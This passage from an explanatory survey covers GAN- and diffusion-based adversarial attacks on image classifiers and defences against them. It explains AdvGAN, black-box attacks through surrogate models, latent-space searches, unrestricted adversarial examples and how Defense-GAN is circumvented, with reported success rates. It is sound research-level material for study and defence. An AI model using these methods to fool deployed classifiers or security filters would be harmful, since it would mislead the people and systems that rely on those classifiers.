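The attacker needs the classifier's gradient only while training the generator. After that, AdvGAN makes 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation attack. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) treats AdvGAN as a special case of training a network to approximate the best attack within a budget. In this view, the GAN is mainly a fast substitute for PGD, though it may not be an exact one. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) reports that attacks from trained networks differ considerably from gradient-based ones.

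The discriminator seemed to help. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three loss terms and 91.1% of the time without the GAN term. This is surprising, because the limit on each pixel's change was the same and the GAN term only gives the generator another objective to meet. The term may have made the generator easier to train.

Xiao and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked photographs for two seconds, and they judged the attacked one more realistic 49.4% of the time. But no pixel value had changed by more than 0.01, which is about 2.5 levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1. Changes that small would be hard to see even if the attack had been trained without a discriminator.

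AdvGAN was much weaker against adversarially trained classifiers. When the attacker trained the generator on an undefended version of the classifier, at most 18.7% of attacks succeeded on MNIST and 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Fooling a classifier that the attacker can't inspect

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't compute the target's gradient but may be able to see its outputs. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of the target on those outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. They tested one version in which the copy stayed fixed and another in which they kept retraining it on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. The table gives the attack success rates.

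| Target | Frozen copy | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The generator can fool a frozen copy of the target classifier by exploiting errors that the target doesn't make. Retraining the copy removes those errors and leaves the ones it shares with the target. Frozen and retrained reward models differ in much the same way.

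Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who can't even see the target's answers. The attacker knows only that the target belongs to some class of classifiers $\mathcal{F}$, such as those with a particular architecture, and has data similar to its training set. The generator $g$ then plays the game

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y\big)\big],$$

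where $g$ must keep each image within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$. The classifier $f$ keeps learning to label the attacked images correctly. The game is not a GAN, as Bose and colleagues point out, because neither network tries to distinguish real images from generated ones.

The inner minimum is the lowest loss that any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve on the attacked images. The generator is therefore trained to produce a dataset that is hard for every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, rather than to exploit the weaknesses of one network. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only linear classifiers and the best one against this attack has weights $(3, 4)$, a generator with a budget of 0.1 per pixel moves every positive point by $(-0.1, -0.1)$ and every negative point by $(0.1, 0.1)$, which brings the two classes closer together. If the classifiers can have curved boundaries, the best attack no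 longer shifts every point in a class by the same amount.

Bose and colleagues prove that the order of moves doesn't matter if the generator can be any function within the budget and $\mathcal{F}$ is convex. Neural networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex set, so the proof is only a guide in practice. They find it essential to train $f$ on unaltered images too, since real targets classify those well.

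Bose and colleagues trained a generator against a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and its attack made five kinds of network misclassify 85% to 98% of images. The best competing attack reached 59% to 65%. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks share non-robust features, because an attack that succeeds against many architectures can't depend on the peculiarities of one. But the generator's attack raised the error of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Bose and colleagues left scaling the method to ImageNet as an open problem.

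The same kind of contest can also defend a classifier. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes a method in which the classifier replaces the discriminator and becomes more robust by training against a generator of adversarial examples.

### Searching a GAN's latent space

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, left the finished generator unchanged and searched for latent vectors whose images change the classifier's answer. To start from a real image $x$, they first trained an inverter $I$, a network that estimates which latent vector would produce it. Its loss is low when $G(I(x))$ is close to $x$ and $I(G(z))$ is close to $z$. The adversarial example is then $G(z^*)$, with

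$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The attack minimises the distance between latent vectors rather than between pixels. The simpler of the two search methods tries 5,000 random vectors close to $I(x)$ and searches further away if none changes the classifier's answer. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees.

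The resulting changes are visible and often meaningful. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The search changed the label "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. But the definition requires only that the classifier's label changes, not that the new label is wrong, and "tower" may be a reasonable label once a tree has become a tower. The classifier in that experiment was also only 71.3% accurate.

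*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) searches the latent space by gradient descent instead, and reports smaller visible changes than an earlier latent-space method. It uses the size of the latent change to measure a classifier's robustness. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also searches a GAN's latent space, but with an evolutionary algorithm.

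### Adversarial examples without an original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did away with the original image. They used a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class label as well as a noise vector. The attacker asks it for one class, the source, and looks for a noise vector $z$ whose image the target classifier assigns to another. The search minimises

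$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid x), \qquad x = G(z, y_{\text{source}}).$$

The first term rewards fooling the classifier $f$. The second keeps $z$ close to a random starting vector $z^0$, since the search might otherwise find the same image every time. The third uses a classifier $c$, trained with the GAN, to check that the image still shows the source class.

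When an image has no original to supply its true label, someone has to decide what it shows. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. This definition includes ordinary mistakes. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network has 98.4% accuracy on real digits, so about 160 of the 10,000 test images meet the definition without any attack.

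Song and colleagues had five people label each image and took the majority answer. In the table, the GAN attack counts as successful if the majority chose the source class for an image made to fool the classifier.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Attack within a budget | GAN attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet, street-number digits | 59.9% | 84.2% |
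| ResNet, male and female faces | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how often a small change can fool the classifier, while the second depends heavily on how well the generator produces images of the source class. Still, the results show that resistance to small changes doesn't extend to new images of the same class. Even a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at most 5.8% errors under changes of up to 0.1 misclassified images that people mostly recognised (88.8%). The guarantee still holds, because it covers only changes within that limit.

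The images weren't perfectly realistic. In one test, people shown a generated digit next to a real one identified the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. They identified digits altered by a PGD attack 92.9% of the time when the attack's budget was large enough to succeed about as often as the generated digits.

Most of these errors were specific to one network. Song and colleagues removed the images that people found invalid, then tested other classifiers on the digits made to fool Mądry's network. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, and four other classifiers got between 77.1% and 93.7% right. The generator in *Adversarial Example Games* produced far more transferable errors, probably because the classifier it trained against kept learning.

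Song and colleagues argue that standard and unrestricted attacks both work because they produce inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and ordinary training gives no guarantee for such inputs. This argument applies even to a perfect generator, because the search selects the rare images that the classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues also apply the linear explanation of adversarial examples to the latent vector.

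### Attacks on generative models

Some generative models, such as variational autoencoders and VAE-GANs, take an image as input, so an attacker can target them directly. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagine a sender who uses such a model to compress pictures. The attacker gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the compressed version into a different picture that the attacker chose.

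The most effective of the three attacks changes the image until its latent vector is close to that of the target image. On photographs of house numbers, the model reconstructed about 85 of 100 altered images as convincing zeros. On MNIST, random noise as large as the attack's changes didn't noticeably affect the reconstructions.

Another attack used a classifier that reads the latent vector. On MNIST, the attack fooled this classifier every time, but many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit. Fooling the classifier was easier than making the decoder produce a picture that people would recognise as the target.

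Kos and colleagues see their results as further evidence that adversarial examples are a general phenomenon in current neural networks. Their attacks mislead the encoder, however, and a standard GAN generator has no encoder and takes only noise as input, so the results don't apply to it directly.

### Defense-GAN

If a generator can produce only realistic images, it might also remove adversarial perturbations. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images and used it to replace every input $x$ before classification:

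$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 , \qquad \text{answer} = f(G(z^*)).$$

The method approximates $z^*$ with 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points. It assumes that attacked images lie off the data manifold and that the generator can't reproduce the perturbation. But with too many steps, the reconstruction started to include some of the adversarial noise.

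The table shows the accuracy of four MNIST classifiers under FGSM with changes of up to 0.3. A white-box attacker knows the weights and the defence. The black-box attacker here used a substitute network.

| Classifier | No defence, white-box | Defense-GAN, white-box | Defense-GAN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| B | 2.2% | 95.6% | 90.6% |
| C | 33.1% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
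| D | 3.8% | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The last two columns show higher accuracy against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks. It should be no higher, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this pattern as a sign that a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Samangouei and colleagues attributed some of the protection to the difficulty of computing a gradient through hundreds of search steps.

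An attacker can avoid that computation by searching among the generator's own images. The attacker looks for a latent vector with

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(G(z)) \neq y .$$

An ideal Defense-GAN would return $G(z)$ unchanged, because the generator can already produce it, and the classifier would misclassify it. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that this ideal version of the defence has 0% accuracy under attack. The actual system kept 55% accuracy on MNIST because imperfections made the theoretically optimal attack fail. Some of that protection therefore seems to come from the search for $z^*$ not working as intended.

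The 0% figure also shows that a generator never trained against the classifier could still produce adversarial examples for it, close to real digits. Restricting inputs to the generator's range is therefore not enough to remove them. *Generative Models for Security* similarly warns that adversarial examples made by generative models may defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

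### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. NatADiff, for example, generates adversarial images with a diffusion model, much as Song and colleagues did with a GAN.

Diffusion models can also replace Defense-GAN's search. This defence, called purification, adds random noise to the input and then has the model remove it, in the hope that the perturbation disappears with the noise. It needs enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that the content of the image is destroyed.

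Purification is hard to evaluate as a defence for two of the reasons given in *Obfuscated Gradients*. The added noise makes the gradient random, and the many denoising steps can make it vanish or explode. A fair test has to average the gradient over many random draws and compute it reliably through the denoising steps. Re-evaluations along these lines have found substantially lower robust accuracies than those first reported for diffusion purification.

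Generated images have been more dependable as extra data for adversarial training. Robust overfitting is partly due to limited data, and a generative model can supply far more images than the original training set. Rob-GAN's images had already helped in this way, and Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a classifier on images from diffusion models and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

These classifiers are also easier to test than a system with purification. Once trained, they run without the generative model, so an attacker can compute the input gradient in the usual way.
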